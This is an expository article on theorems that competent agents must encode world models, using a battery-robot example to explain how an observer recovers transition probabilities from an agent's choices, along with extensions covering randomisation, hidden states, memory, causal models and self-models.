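The observer raises k until the robot's first action switches from recharge to fetch. This happens at k = 4, so the observer estimates the probability as 4/10, or 0.4. The estimate is coarse with so few tries, since the switch would also come at k = 4 if the true probability were 0.43. More tries give a finer estimate, and repeating the procedure for every state, action and next state recovers the whole transition function. The robot doesn't have to make the trips, because the observer needs only its first action for each goal.

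A robot that switched at the wrong point would fail at some of these goals. If its battery wore out, so that low-battery fetches left it flat with probability 0.6, but it still switched at k = 4, then for that goal it would choose an alternative that succeeds with probability 0.17 over one that succeeds with probability 0.83. That is a failure rate of 0.8.

An imperfect robot may choose the less likely alternative when the two are about equally likely. If δ = 0.5, it may do so as long as that alternative is at least half as likely as the other. It could then switch at k = 3, 4 or 5, and the observer's estimate could be anything from 0.3 to 0.5. With δ = 0.1, it would have to switch at k = 4.

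### How accurate is the recovered model?

In general, the switch comes near the average number of times the event happens. If the event has probability P, the average over m tries is mP, with a standard deviation of √(mP(1 − P)). Richens and colleagues prove that the switch is at most √(1/(1 − δ)) standard deviations from the average. For 50 tries with P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the average is 25 and the standard deviation is about 3.5, so the switch is at most about 3.7 tries from 25. Dividing that distance by 50 gives a maximum error of about 0.075 in the estimate of P.

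Each try adds two steps to the sequence, one for making the attempt and one for its outcome. With the first action, 50 tries therefore make a goal of depth 101. In terms of the depth n, the estimate P̂ satisfies

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

| Goal depth n | Failure rate δ | True probability P | Largest possible error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.167 |
| 101 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.075 |
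| 101 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.224 |
| 901 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.075 |
| 101 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.015 |

When δ is small and n is large, Richens and colleagues also prove a better bound, which shrinks roughly as δ/√n plus 1/n.

The last row of the table shows a weakness with rare events. The estimate for an event with probability 0.01 can be off by 0.015, so it could be zero. Such an event is more likely than not to be absent from 50 tries, so even a perfect robot would choose "at most k" for every k, just as it would if the event were impossible. Richens and colleagues conclude that an agent with limited foresight or skill need not learn about rare transitions. Such an agent might therefore not know about a rare but serious event, such as a battery fire.

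### Agents with only immediate goals

The bound implies almost nothing about agents with very shallow goals. A single try takes a depth of three, and with only one try even a perfect robot reveals only whether the probability is above or below one half.

Richens and colleagues prove a separate theorem about agents whose goals all concern the very next state. Such an agent can be optimal even though its policy places no limit on any single transition probability. If every action has the same effect, any choice is optimal for any immediate goal, whatever the probabilities are. An observer who sees only the agent's choices can never rule out such an environment, so every probability between 0 and 1 remains possible.

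The agent may still need some information about transitions. If the battery robot is on low and its goal is to be on low at the next step, it must fetch, because recharging never leaves the battery low. It therefore has to know which action is more likely to work, but not how likely, since fetching would still be the better choice if it worked one time in a hundred. An observer could learn more about that probability by having the robot choose between betting on the transition and betting on a fair coin, because the observer already knows the coin's probability. The theorem assumes that the observer has no such reference point, and longer goals provide one by comparing a transition with itself over many tries.

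### How demanding are the goals?

The definition of competence covers every goal up to depth n. The number of such goals grows doubly exponentially with n, as Cifuentes (2026) points out in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, which extends the theorem to agents that randomise and cannot see everything. The proof by Richens and colleagues requires competence at far fewer goals, about one per value of k for each transition that the observer wants to recover.

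These goals are still unusual. "Go flat on at most 20 of 50 fetches" takes only a few words, but writing it out as a set of alternatives means listing every order in which this could happen. That goal and its opposite, going flat on more than 20, together cover 2⁵⁰ sequences, or about a thousand trillion. It also seems unlikely that anyone would train a robot to go flat a particular number of times. Richens and colleagues expect that other, more natural sets of tasks would also be enough, but leave finding them to future work.

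A more serious difficulty is that one failure rate must hold for all the goals. Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *World Models in Pieces* that no imperfect agent can meet this requirement at every depth, because failures compound. Suppose a robot is 88 per cent as successful as the best policy at some goal. A deeper goal could require it to achieve that goal N times in a row, returning to its starting state after each round. If its success relative to the best policy is the same in every round, the robot is only 0.88ᴺ times as successful overall. Its failure rate passes 0.5 after six rounds and 0.9 after 19.

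This calculation assumes that the robot treats each round as it would treat the goal on its own. An agent that receives the whole sequence as its goal might treat the rounds differently, so the argument does not cover every imperfect agent. It does cover agents whose failures come from a fixed weakness, such as never recharging. Richens and colleagues emphasise that even an agent that usually fails must have an accurate model if n is large enough. Lu and colleagues give a reason to think such agents are rare, since an agent that is poor at short goals will usually be hopeless at very long ones.

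Lu and colleagues prefer to test competence one transition at a time. This allows for a robot that models its battery reliably but knows nothing about the stairs, which is closer to how real skills are distributed.

### A test on agents that break the assumption

Richens and colleagues tested whether the recovery procedure still worked on agents with uneven competence. They generated an environment with 20 states and 5 actions, in which each action could lead to at most five different states. Each agent moved at random for between 500 and 10,000 steps, built a model from what it had observed and then used that model to plan. The recovery procedure had access only to the agent's choices.

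The experiment used a simpler version of the procedure, which compares unbroken runs. In the workshop, a perfect robot would choose to aim for 11 flat batteries in a row over 20 safe fetches in a row, because 0.4¹¹ is slightly larger than 0.6²⁰, but it would choose the 20 safe fetches over 12 flat batteries. These two choices give an estimate of about 0.405 for the chance of a flat battery. The first two runs each have a probability below 1 in 20,000, so a robot that chose badly between them would lose almost nothing in practice. Its failure rate could still be high, because the definition measures failure relative to the best policy, however unlikely success is.

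Every set of agents failed completely on some goals, so δ was 1 and the theorem guaranteed nothing, but the procedure still worked. With goals of depth 10, the average error in the recovered probabilities was 0.171 for agents with 500 steps of experience and 0.066 for agents with 10,000. Richens and colleagues measured the greatest depth at which each agent kept its average failure rate to 4 per cent. The error fell roughly as one over the square root of that depth, the same rate as in the theorem's main bound. Good average performance may therefore be enough for the procedure to work in practice, at least in small environments like this one.

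Asking the same agents about deeper goals soon stopped reducing the error much. For the agents with 10,000 steps, it fell to 0.032 at depth 100 and was still 0.031 at depth 600. A likely explanation is that the procedure had by then recovered the agents' own models, and the remaining error came from the agents' mistakes about the environment.

These agents had explicit models from the start, so the experiment shows that an observer can extract a model from an imperfect agent's choices, but not that an agent trained without a model will develop one. The second claim depends on the theorem, which applies to any sufficiently competent agent, however it was made.

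### What the policy contains

The theorem shows that the policy encodes a model, but not that the agent plans with it. Richens and colleagues also make no claim about what the agent knows in any deeper sense. The theorem doesn't show where in the agent the information is, because the recovery procedure uses only the agent's choices.

The robot could even satisfy the theorem by storing a list of the correct first action for each of the observer's questions, although no entry predicts the result of a fetch.

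One can object that no real agent could store such a list, because there are far too many goals. A compact procedure that computes the answers from transition probabilities would need much less memory. This is a good reason to expect an agent that can handle every goal up to a large depth to have something more like an ordinary model. But the theorem does not include this argument about storage. The argument is also much weaker for an agent that handles only the goals used in the proof, since 50 tries require only about 50 entries per transition.

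Richens and colleagues' second theorem shows that an agent can be perfect at every immediate goal without a model of this kind, and the earlier examples of simple regulators show that it can do a single long-running job without one too. A lay summary of the work, *General agents need world models*, therefore goes too far in claiming that there is "no capability without understanding". Still, the main theorem establishes far more than Conant and Ashby did, since a rule that always gives the same action could not pass its tests.

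### Beliefs or facts?

Economists and philosophers could already derive a model from an agent's behaviour. Representation theorems, such as the statistician Leonard Savage's, show that an agent whose preferences obey certain axioms of rationality acts as if it were maximising expected utility under some probabilities. These probabilities describe the agent's beliefs, which may be false.

Suppose the robot believes that only one low-battery fetch in ten leaves it flat, and acts on that belief. It will switch from recharge to fetch at k = 1. Its choices are consistent, so a representation theorem can credit it with the belief that the probability is 0.1. But at k = 1 it chooses an alternative with a true probability of 0.046 over one with a true probability of 0.954, so its failure rate is at least 0.95. Richens and colleagues can recover the facts because they define competence by success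 in the real environment, and this robot does not meet their definition for any δ below 0.95.

Richens and colleagues also consider an agent that is nearly optimal according to its own model, whether or not that model is true. The same procedure then recovers the agent's model. They regard this as a representation theorem with weaker assumptions than Savage's, because it requires only the action the agent picks rather than a full ranking of the actions.

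So an observer who doesn't know whether an agent is competent cannot tell whether the procedure has recovered facts about the environment or the agent's mistakes. Lu and colleagues prove that if a policy performs poorly on every goal in some set, one can construct a false model of the environment in which the same policy would perform well. We therefore need independent evidence that an agent succeeds in its environment to learn about that environment from its choices.

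### When the environment changes

An agent can also be versatile by coping with changes in its environment while its goal stays the same. Richens and Everitt (2024) proved in *Robust agents learn causal world models* that this kind of versatility requires a causal model. Such a model specifies which variables influence which others, so the agent can use it to predict what happens when something interferes with one of them.

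Suppose damp air often makes the workshop floor wet. The floor is wet with probability 0.8 when the air is damp and 0.1 when the air is dry. The robot earns a point for guessing correctly whether the floor is wet. It cannot observe the air or the floor, but someone tells it about any interference before it guesses.

First, the observer tells the robot that someone will make the air damp with probability q, and will otherwise mop the floor dry. The floor is then wet with probability 0.8q, so the best guess changes from "dry" to "wet" when q reaches 0.625. From this, the observer can calculate that damp air leads to a wet floor with probability 0.5/0.625 = 0.8. Next, the observer replaces the mopping with a machine that dries the air. The floor is now wet with probability 0.8q + 0.1(1 − q), and the guess changes when q reaches about 0.57. Since the observer already knows the 0.8, they can now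 calculate the 0.1, which is the probability that the floor is wet when the air is dry.

The robot's guesses also show which way the influence runs. If a wet floor made the air damp, and not the other way round, then humidifying or drying the air would not affect the floor, and the robot's best guess would be the same in both cases. No amount of data about how often damp air and wet floors occur together could show the direction by itself.

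Richens and Everitt prove that the method works in almost all environments that meet their assumptions. If an agent makes the best decision after every change of this kind to any variable, the observer can recover the whole causal structure behind the agent's payoff, including variables the agent never observes. The exceptions are special cases, such as a variable that affects how much the payoff varies but not its average. If the agent has a little regret, the observer can recover an approximate model, which may miss weak influences. When the regret is small, the model's errors grow in proportion to it. Richens and Everitt also prove the converse, that an approximately correct causal model is enough for an agent to adapt with little regret.

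Richens and colleagues compare the two results and conclude that adapting to new environments requires strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals in an old one. If dampness and wetness are both part of the workshop's state, the transition function gives the probability of each combination at the next step, which is all a robot needs to plan for any goal. But almost any such set of probabilities is compatible with dampness influencing wetness or with wetness influencing dampness. The transition function contains some causal information, because it predicts the effects of the agent's own actions. If the robot could switch on the humidifier, the transition function would include the effect on the floor.

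The 2024 theorem also makes stronger assumptions. The agent must cope with interference in every variable, which Richens and Everitt acknowledge is a large set of changes. They expect an agent robust to fewer changes to have a less complete causal model, but they do not prove it. They also assume that the agent's decision does not affect the variables that determine its payoff, which is true of a robot guessing about the floor but not of one carrying parts across it. Ceriscioli and Mohan later removed this assumption in *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (2025).

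The forum post *summary of robust agents learn causal world model* welcomes the result but objects to the phrase "world model", which its author takes to mean a distinct part of the agent that it consults when reasoning. The theorem shows only that an observer can reconstruct a causal model from the agent's decisions, just as one can reconstruct a utility function from a person's consistent bets without finding one inside the person. Richens and colleagues accept the same limit for their own theorem.

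Another objection in the post is that the agent is told about each change directly, whereas a real robot would have to notice the humidifier through its sensors. Richens and Everitt had anticipated this. An agent that can cope without being told about a change could still cope if it were told, by ignoring the message, so their theorem also applies to agents that aren't told.

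## Does that result survive randomness, hidden states and narrower goals?

Richens and colleagues proved their theorem for an agent that never randomises, sees the full state of its environment, and stays within a single failure rate on every goal up to some depth. Many trained agents meet none of these conditions. Common reinforcement-learning methods produce policies that choose actions at random with learned probabilities, a robot's sensors miss most of a room, and a system that does well on average can still fail completely at particular goals.

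Several papers from 2026 relax these conditions. In the cases they cover, an observer can still learn something about the environment from the agent's choices, but how much the observer can learn depends heavily on what the goals are about.

### Agents that randomise

Cifuentes keeps the either-or goals of the original proof but lets the agent pick its first action at random. Take again the goals about ten fetches on a low battery, each of which leaves the robot flat with probability 0.4. With k = 4, the chance that at most four go flat is 0.633, and the chance that more than four do is 0.367. If the robot commits to the first alternative (by fetching) with probability q, its chance of success is at most

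0.633q + 0.367(1 − q).

To stay within a failure rate of 0.1, the robot's chance of success must be at least 0.9 × 0.633, or about 0.57, so q must be at least 0.76. By the same reasoning, at k = 3 it must recharge with probability at least 0.74. The robot's more likely action therefore still switches at k = 4, and an observer who knows its action probabilities still gets an estimate of 0.4. With a failure rate of 0.2, either action could be more likely at k = 3, so the estimate could be 0.3 or 0.4.

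The method stops working at a failure rate of 0.5. A robot that tosses a coin to choose between the two alternatives can succeed half the time whatever the probabilities are, and no policy can succeed more than 100% of the time, so the robot's failure rate is never above 0.5. But an observer can't learn the probabilities from its choices, because they are random. The next table compares the error bounds for 50 tries and a true probability of 0.5.

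| Failure rate δ | Largest error if the agent never randomises | Largest error if it may randomise |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.075 | 0.121 |
| 0.4 | 0.091 | 0.178 |
| 0.49 | 0.099 | 0.271 |
| 0.9 | 0.224 | no bound |

For any fixed δ below one half, the error still shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the number of tries. Cifuentes attributes the cut-off at one half to the either-or form of the goals, so a different set of goals might avoid it.

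Cifuentes finds the weaker bounds natural and compares them with tests for prime numbers, where a randomised test can rely on simpler number theory than the efficient deterministic one. But a looser bound limits only what this observer can extract, so it doesn't prove that a randomising agent knows less.

### Goals with two alternatives

The original goals also combine a huge number of alternative sequences. Cifuentes proves that two are enough. The proof uses goals that compare unbroken runs, as in the experiment by Richens and colleagues. For example, the robot must choose between 11 flat batteries in a row and 20 safe fetches in a row.

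Suppose p is the chance of going flat, and the two runs have lengths r and s. The runs are equally likely when pʳ = (1 − p)ˢ. The observer fixes s and varies r to find the ratio r/s at which the robot switches, and this ratio determines p. The error in the estimate of p shrinks in proportion to log n / n, where n sets the length of the runs. For an imperfect agent and long runs, this is much faster than the original rate of 1/√n.

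The improvement comes from runs quickly becoming less likely as they get longer. Suppose the robot's failure rate is 0.4, so it may choose an alternative only if that alternative is at least 60 per cent as likely as the other. Each extra flat battery multiplies the chance of a run by 0.4. When the other option is 20 safe fetches, the robot must therefore choose a run of 10 flat batteries, may choose either option when the run is 11, and must refuse a run of 12. The observer's estimate is then 0.39 or about 0.405. With the counting goals and 20 tries, the odds change slowly from one k to the next, so the estimate for the same robot could be 0.35, 0.4 or 0.45.

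This is an improvement in the number and size of the goals, but perhaps not in how natural they are, because the robot must still choose between very unlikely runs. The proof also covers only agents that don't randomise. Cifuentes does not combine the two extensions.

### Hidden states, but goals that mention them

Richens and colleagues left open what an agent must learn about the parts of its environment it cannot see. Cifuentes finds that an observer can still recover the transition probabilities between hidden states, with the same error bound as for randomising agents.

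To see why, suppose the robot's gauge is broken but its goals still refer to the true battery level. Its first action must commit it to either "at most k" or "more than k" flat batteries in its first ten fetches on low. After that, it can fetch and recharge at random. It will eventually make ten fetches on low, though it won't know when. Because these goals have no deadline, moving at random is as good as following a plan, and the number of flat batteries follows the same binomial distribution as before. Only the first action requires judgement, and a robot with zero failure rate must still switch at k = 4.

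Cifuentes admits that this is counterintuitive, since it holds even if every state looks the same to the agent. It holds because the agent can achieve such a goal without ever finding out that it has. A penalty for slowness might make the theorem false, because moving at random would no longer be optimal.

The result fails if the goals concern only what the agent observes. Cifuentes gives the extreme case in which all states produce the same observation, so the best policies don't depend on the transition probabilities. In a less extreme case, which is not in the paper, the robot can tell only whether its battery has gone flat. The battery drops from high to low with probability 0.3 and from low to flat with probability 0.4. We can compare it with a second battery that has these two probabilities swapped, with both batteries starting fully charged.

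The number of fetches before the robot goes flat is the sum of two waiting times, one for each drop, and their order doesn't affect the sum. For example, with either battery, the robot goes flat on its second fetch with probability 0.12 and on its third with probability 0.156. Recharging starts the process again, so no experiment the robot can run will distinguish the two batteries.

Every policy therefore does equally well with both batteries at any goal about going flat, so an observer who studies only such goals can't tell which battery the robot has. A goal about the true level does distinguish them. The chance that at most three of ten low-battery fetches go flat is 0.382 with the first battery and 0.650 with the second, so a competent robot must recharge in one case and fetch in the other. The robot's sensors can't provide the information it needs, so without another source it could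 be competent at these goals only by luck. A trainer who can read the true level could supply that information, for example by telling the robot which goals it has achieved.

### How average regret limits wrong bets

Nayebi also allows randomness and hidden states, but replaces the single failure rate with an average. The whole argument depends on a small calculation about bets.

Suppose an agent must bet for or against some event, and the better bet wins with probability ½ + m. The margin m measures how far the bet is from a coin toss. If the agent makes the wrong bet with probability w, its chance of winning is

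V = (1 − w)(½ + m) + w(½ − m) = ½ + m − 2mw.

The best achievable chance is V* = ½ + m, so the regret is

δ = 1 − V/V* = 4mw / (1 + 2m).

With a margin of 0.25, this is two-thirds of w, and the fraction grows with the margin. If regret averages 0.05 over many bets, the probability that a bet has a margin of at least 0.25 and the agent gets it wrong is at most 0.05 ÷ ⅔, or 0.075.

That figure limits the share of all bets that both have such a margin and are wrong. If half of all bets have the margin, the agent gets at most 15 per cent of those wrong. If only one in ten does, the limit rises to 75 per cent, which rules out very little. Bets that are nearly coin tosses reveal little about the agent, because a wrong choice adds almost nothing to its regret. Nayebi also has to exclude sets of bets in which the same side is nearly always right. A robot that always bets against a battery fire would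 have low regret on bets about fires even if it knew nothing about batteries.

When the agent sees the full state, the same calculation gives a new version of the original theorem. Nayebi treats the either-or goals about n tries as bets and averages the regret over all of them. With an average regret of 0.05 and a margin of 0.25, the average error of the recovered probabilities is at most 0.075 plus terms that vanish as n grows. A larger margin lowers the 0.075 towards 0.05, but never below it. In the original theorem the error vanishes as goals get longer, because one failure rate holds for every goal. A bound on the average allows the agent to do very badly on a few transitions, however long the goals are.

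This version fits the agents that Richens and colleagues tested, which failed completely at some goals but did well on average. It also covers agents that randomise, without requiring every failure rate to be below one half.

Nayebi shows that even perfect performance on these bets leaves some causal questions open. Suppose a lamp lights half the time whichever of two buttons the robot presses. In one version, a hidden coin toss alone decides whether it lights. In another, the coin decides what one button does, and the other button always does the opposite. Pressing the other button would have changed the result only in the second version, but the transition probabilities are the same in both, so an observer cannot recover such facts about what would have happened from them.

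### Bets about observations

When states are hidden, Nayebi uses bets about what the agent will observe instead of trying to recover the transition function. A test consists of a sequence of actions and a set of observations that count as success. The agent places a bet, which doesn't affect the environment, and then the actions are carried out for it.

An example is "fetch four times and go flat at some point". For the robot with the broken gauge, the probability of success is 0.43 just after charging and 0.56 after one safe trip, so the better bet changes from "no" to "yes" although the robot's sensors read the same at both moments.

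An agent's predictive state is the list of success probabilities for all tests, given what the agent has done and seen so far. The two batteries with exchanged probabilities always give the same predictive state, because their differences can't be observed. An agent with low average regret on these bets usually picks the right side when the margin is large. Nayebi treats this ability as a minimal kind of predictive world model.

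It falls well short of the predictive state itself. Nayebi proves this with an example that works like a hatch that stays open all day with probability r and otherwise stays shut, whatever the robot does. Every test then succeeds with probability 0, 1 − r, r or 1. If r is above one half, the best strategy is to bet on success in any test that would succeed with the hatch open, and against success in every other test. This strategy is the same for r = 0.6 and r = 0.9, so even a perfect bettor's choices on every possible test reveal only that r is above one half.

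Bets at different odds solve the problem, as they did for the coin of unknown bias. The agent chooses between a test and a lottery that wins with probability λ. Suppose λ takes ten values, 0.05, 0.15 and so on up to 0.95. If r = 0.6, a perfect agent prefers the test "the hatch is open" at six of them, and if r = 0.9, at nine. The share of lotteries it turns down is the observer's estimate. With K evenly spaced values of λ and an average regret of δ, Nayebi proves that

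mean squared error ≤ 2δ + 1/(4K²).

With ten values and no regret, the typical error is at most 0.05. An average regret of 0.01 raises the limit to 0.15, and one of 0.05 raises it to 0.32, which is a weak guarantee for a number between 0 and 1. Adding lotteries doesn't help with this, because it reduces only the second term.

If the probabilities of a finite set of tests determine those of all other tests, and update by a linear rule, the observer can recover that rule too. Nayebi expects this to hold only in restricted settings, such as short, resettable workflows.

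The two papers therefore answer different versions of the question that Richens and colleagues left open. Cifuentes assumes competence at goals about hidden states and recovers how those states change, while Nayebi assumes competence at bets about observations and recovers only predictions of observations. The version that applies to a trained agent depends on what its training rewarded. A simulator can reward a robot according to its true battery level, but a robot that learns only from its own sensors can't learn more than the predictive state.

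### What the memory must keep apart

An agent that can't see the full state has to act on its memory. As the example of the coin with unknown bias showed, the agent incurs regret if its memory merges two histories that require opposite bets, because it then bets wrongly half the time on average. Nayebi generalizes this into a limit that applies beyond the coin example.

Let q be the probability that a randomly chosen test and pair of histories have this problem, with a margin of at least 0.25 on both sides. The average regret is then at least q/3, so an agent with an average regret of 0.05 can have this problem in at most 15 per cent of cases. The theorem holds for any kind of memory, whether or not the agent calculates probabilities.

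*What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (Yamin, Deka and colleagues, 2026) proves a similar result for agents that work towards long-term goals instead of placing bets. The agent works in one of several environments without being told which. Suppose a robot could be in either of two workshops that look identical at a junction, but the charger is to the left in one and to the right in the other. The robot always passes the junction, and a wrong turn there reduces its value, measured from the start, by one unit. If it comes within 0.1 of the best possible value in both workshops, the probabilities of its memory states at the junction must differ between the workshops by at least 0.8, where 0 means identical and 1 means that no memory state occurs in both.

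Yamin and colleagues call two environments control-equivalent if the same actions are nearly optimal in both for every goal and state. A robot doesn't need to distinguish two workshops whose floors differ in grip if the difference never changes what it should do. Even when the environments aren't equivalent, the robot can ignore the difference if some action is good enough in both.

Their second theorem is about recovering the transition probabilities from memory. It needs extra goals that each test a prediction one step ahead, and it assumes that the memory already contains enough information to estimate how well each action would do at those goals. The result depends mostly on that assumption. It shows that a memory which supports many one-step predictions also supports a model, whereas the first theorem derives a fact about memory from good performance.

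Nayebi draws three further conclusions from the memory theorem, and their names promise more than the proofs deliver:

- **Modularity.** If the tests fall into separate groups, such as tests about the battery and tests about the shelves, low average regret limits the merging within each group. With an average regret of 0.01 and a margin of 0.25, the limit is 6 per cent for a group that makes up half the tests, but 60 per cent for one that makes up a twentieth. This "informational modularity" means that the memory holds what each group needs. It does not mean that different parts of the memory hold it.
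- **Regime tracking.** Suppose the charger has power by day but usually not by night, and the robot can't see a clock. If the same test calls for opposite confident bets in the two regimes, the memory must usually distinguish them. Nayebi compares such variables to emotions, which also affect many decisions at once, but makes no claim about feelings. The proof requires only that the memory differ when the bet arrives, so it does not show that one lasting variable influences everything the agent does.
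- **Convergence.** The result on matching memories, which came up with the coin of unknown bias, holds as regret approaches zero. It also requires that neither memory keep more than the confident bets need. Trained networks have no obvious reason to be so economical. Even when two memories do match, the match is only a relabelling, so the networks' activations need not look alike.

### What a policy for one reward reveals

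An agent with a single task needs to know much less. In *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026) measure how much an observer learns about an environment from one optimal policy. The agent sees the full state, has no memory and never randomises, so its policy is a list with one action for each state. With n states and m actions, there are mⁿ possible policies.

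The observer starts by treating all possible sets of transition probabilities as equally likely. Suppose "fetch on low" is best in some environment. Swapping the effects of fetching and recharging on low gives another, equally likely environment in which "recharge on low" is best. By the same argument, every list is optimal in an equal share of the possible environments. Ties are too rare to affect the calculation. Learning which list is optimal therefore cuts the possibilities by a factor of mⁿ, which provides n log₂ m bits of information.

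For 20 states and 5 actions, the size of Richens and colleagues' test environment, this comes to about 46 bits. The transition function has 20 × 5 × 19 = 1,900 free parameters, so the observer gains about one fortieth of a bit per parameter. The total is the same for every non-constant reward that depends on the state, whether the agent maximises its sum over a fixed period, its discounted sum or its long-run average. No single policy of this kind could carry more, since only 5²⁰ such policies exist.

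These bits concern which action is best in each state. If a robot recharges when its battery is low, the observer learns that recharging is better in that state, but not how often fetching would drain the battery completely. The bits also measure what the observer learns, which can be far more than the agent stores. Suppose an environment has 20 states and five buttons, and the optimal policy is to press the third button every time. By the theorem, this policy also carries 46 bits, because it reveals the best action in all 20 states. But a machine could follow it with a single wire and no sensor. Harwood and colleagues do not discuss this case, though it follows from their proof, in which every policy carries the same amount of information.

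The total also depends on the observer's starting beliefs. Someone who already knows that a robot should recharge a low battery learns nothing from seeing it do so. Harwood and colleagues extend the result to any starting beliefs that treat the actions symmetrically, but leave near-optimal policies, randomness, memory and hidden states to future work.

### Partial models for limited abilities

Most agents can pursue more than one goal but not every possible goal. *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs* (Khetarpal, Comanici and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that are competent with only some of the actions they could attempt. An intent describes what should happen when the agent carries out an action in a given state. An affordance is a state-action pair whose real outcome is close to the intended one. For example, "pick up the block" is an affordance when a robot's hand is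 next to the block, but not when the hand is across the room, because the robot would fail to grasp it.

Their theorem assumes that the agent is good at most long tasks built from afforded actions. An observer can then recover the transition probabilities for those actions, using much the same either-or goals as before. Suppose the agent's chance of success is within 0.1 of the best possible on at least 90 per cent of tasks. With 100 tries, there is at most about a 1.5 per cent chance that the recovered probability is too high by more than 0.155, and the same limit applies to its being too low by that much. The theorem does not cover actions that the tasks never use. For example, a robot that only picks up blocks within reach can do all its tasks without knowing what happens when it grabs at distant ones.

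The bound assumes that the agent's failures are independent across tasks. This is a strong assumption because the tasks differ only in the threshold k. A robot with a wrong belief about its battery would fail at a range of neighbouring thresholds, and the observer would recover that wrong belief.

Khetarpal and colleagues also tested whether partial models are useful for planning. They had a language model predict the results of actions by a simulated robot arm moving blocks together. When the language model first listed which actions were possible, and the planner considered only those, the arm finished a three-block task in five steps on average. When the planner considered every action, the arm had not finished after ten steps. This shows that a partial model can be more useful than an attempt at a full one, but it doesn't show that agents must have either.

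### Only what the tasks test

Nayebi sums up the principle behind these results as "necessity is task-relative". Good performance shows that an agent holds some piece of information only if the agent would have performed worse without it. For example, the robot with the broken gauge must know the order of the battery's two probabilities for one set of goals but can ignore it for another, even in the same workshop. To establish what an agent must know, one therefore needs to know which tasks produced its high score and which facts change the best action in them, as well as the score itself.

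Soltanalian (2026), in *Why Finite Intelligence Works in an Infinite World*, quantifies this principle. As in the "Gooder Regulator" theorem, the agent must summarise its evidence before it learns its task. For a given set of possible tasks, Soltanalian defines the least information the summary must keep to hold regret below a chosen level on every task. Regret is measured against an agent that kept all the evidence, so it excludes losses from uncertainty that nobody could have removed.

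The number of tasks is a poor guide to this quantity. There are infinitely many bets on whether one shelf is full, one for each possible set of odds, but they all depend on a single probability. Answering infinitely many questions about unrelated shelves would require unlimited memory.

Knowing how hard each task is and how the tasks relate in pairs is also not enough to determine how much the robot must remember. Soltanalian proves this in general, and an example with three shelves illustrates it. Each shelf is full or empty with equal probability, independently of the others. If someone may later ask the robot whether any particular shelf is full, it must remember three bits to be sure of answering correctly. Now suppose the possible questions are whether shelves 1 and 2 match, whether 2 and 3 match, and whether 1 and 3 match. Each answer is still worth one bit, and any two answers are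 still independent. But the third answer follows from the other two, so the robot needs to remember only two bits. Those bits can record which shelves match without recording which are full.

An agent may also store more information than its tasks require. In an example from Soltanalian, the evidence consists of two independent random bits, and the only possible task is to predict the first. A memory with a slightly unreliable copy of the first bit and a perfect copy of the second does no better at this task than a memory with only the unreliable copy, so good performance gives no evidence that an agent has stored the second bit.

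## Does a model of the world have to include the agent?

The theorems about agents with many goals concern what an agent must know about its surroundings. In a 2026 post on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, Nayebi argues that a good world model brings a good self-model with it "just by construction". The reasoning is that an agent with distant goals has to predict the consequences of its own actions, and it must model itself to predict them well.

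If that is right, every proof that an agent has a world model is also a proof that it has a self-model. The argument has some force, because the battery robot's transition table describes what happens when this particular robot fetches, and a robot with a bigger battery would need different numbers. Planning seems to require the robot to predict its own actions as well, since the value of a fetch made now depends on whether the robot will recharge later. An agent that left itself out of its predictions would apparently be unable to plan.

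A commenter objected that one could build an intelligent system and then block its ability to think about itself. Nayebi replied that the system would then perform drastically worse because it could no longer plan effectively. Nayebi added that an agent must model itself even to estimate the transition function. Nayebi applied the same reasoning to computer-controlled characters in arcade games, which have no distant goals and so don't need a world model or the self-model that would come with it.

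### What the paper proves and what the post adds

The post's diagram has one arrow from capability to world models, memory, emotion-like variables and matching representations in different agents, and another from these to subjective experience. Nayebi's paper is about the first connection, and the post says nobody has proved the second. The paper makes no claim about consciousness and allows that experience may depend on how the components combine.

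None of the paper's theorems is about self-models. Nayebi brings up the idea in the post to defend the second arrow. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, a computer scientist, had suggested to Nayebi that how the components are connected could matter for consciousness. Nayebi thinks this is unlikely, partly because a good world model already implies a good self-model. The case for AI consciousness therefore relies on a claim that Nayebi supports in a sentence or two.

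One way to test the claim is to replace the program that chooses the robot's actions and change nothing else. Information that stays accurate after the swap was not about the program. The robot's transition table stays accurate when a reckless program replaces a careful one, and a person could use the same table to drive the robot by remote control.

This test is not in the post, but Nayebi's paper gives the reason for its result. The paper interprets the recovered probabilities as predictions about interventions, written P(s′ | s, do(a)). This is the probability that the next state is s′ if something sets the action to a in state s, and it doesn't depend on the agent's reasons for acting.

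But an agent is more than its program, so the argument could still succeed for other facts about the agent.

### The body

Suppose a robot's gripper can be sound or worn, a worn gripper drops a part in 30 per cent of pickups, and the environment's state includes the gripper's condition. An observer can then use the either-or goals of Richens and colleagues to learn about the gripper. The robot must commit to dropping either at most k parts or more than k parts in its first ten pickups with a worn gripper. The chance of at most two drops is 0.383 and the chance of at most three is 0.650, so a competent robot switches from "more than k" to "at most k" at k = 3, and its policy therefore encodes information about how often part of its own body fails.

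Nayebi's argument works here, but with two limits that neither paper discusses. Richens and colleagues assume that every state can be reached from every other, so the robot must have some way to get a worn gripper repaired. Their theorem doesn't cover a robot that could permanently ruin its gripper or destroy itself by falling down the stairs, though avoiding such damage is probably what a robot would most need a body model for.

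The table may also fail to separate the body from the world. If the gripper never changes and parts fall in 30 per cent of pickups, the cause could be slippery fingers or greasy parts. The transition table is the same either way, so the robot can plan perfectly without knowing the cause. The cause would matter if the robot could clean its fingers or wipe the part, because the table would then have to include the effects of both actions.

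### Future choices

The transition function takes the action as given, so it contains no information about which action the agent will choose. *World models of environment, agent and joint agent-environment systems* (2026) defines separate models of the environment, of the agent, and of the two together. Only the joint model describes the sequence of actions and observations that actually occurs.

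The battery robot shows how much the environment model leaves out. If the robot recharges whenever its battery is low, the battery is high 77 per cent of the time, low 23 per cent of the time and never flat. If it never recharges, the battery is high 49 per cent of the time, low 37 per cent and flat 15 per cent, after rounding. The transition table is the same in both cases, so the robot also needs to know its own policy to predict how often its battery will be flat next month. Richens and colleagues do not prove that a competent agent can make this prediction.

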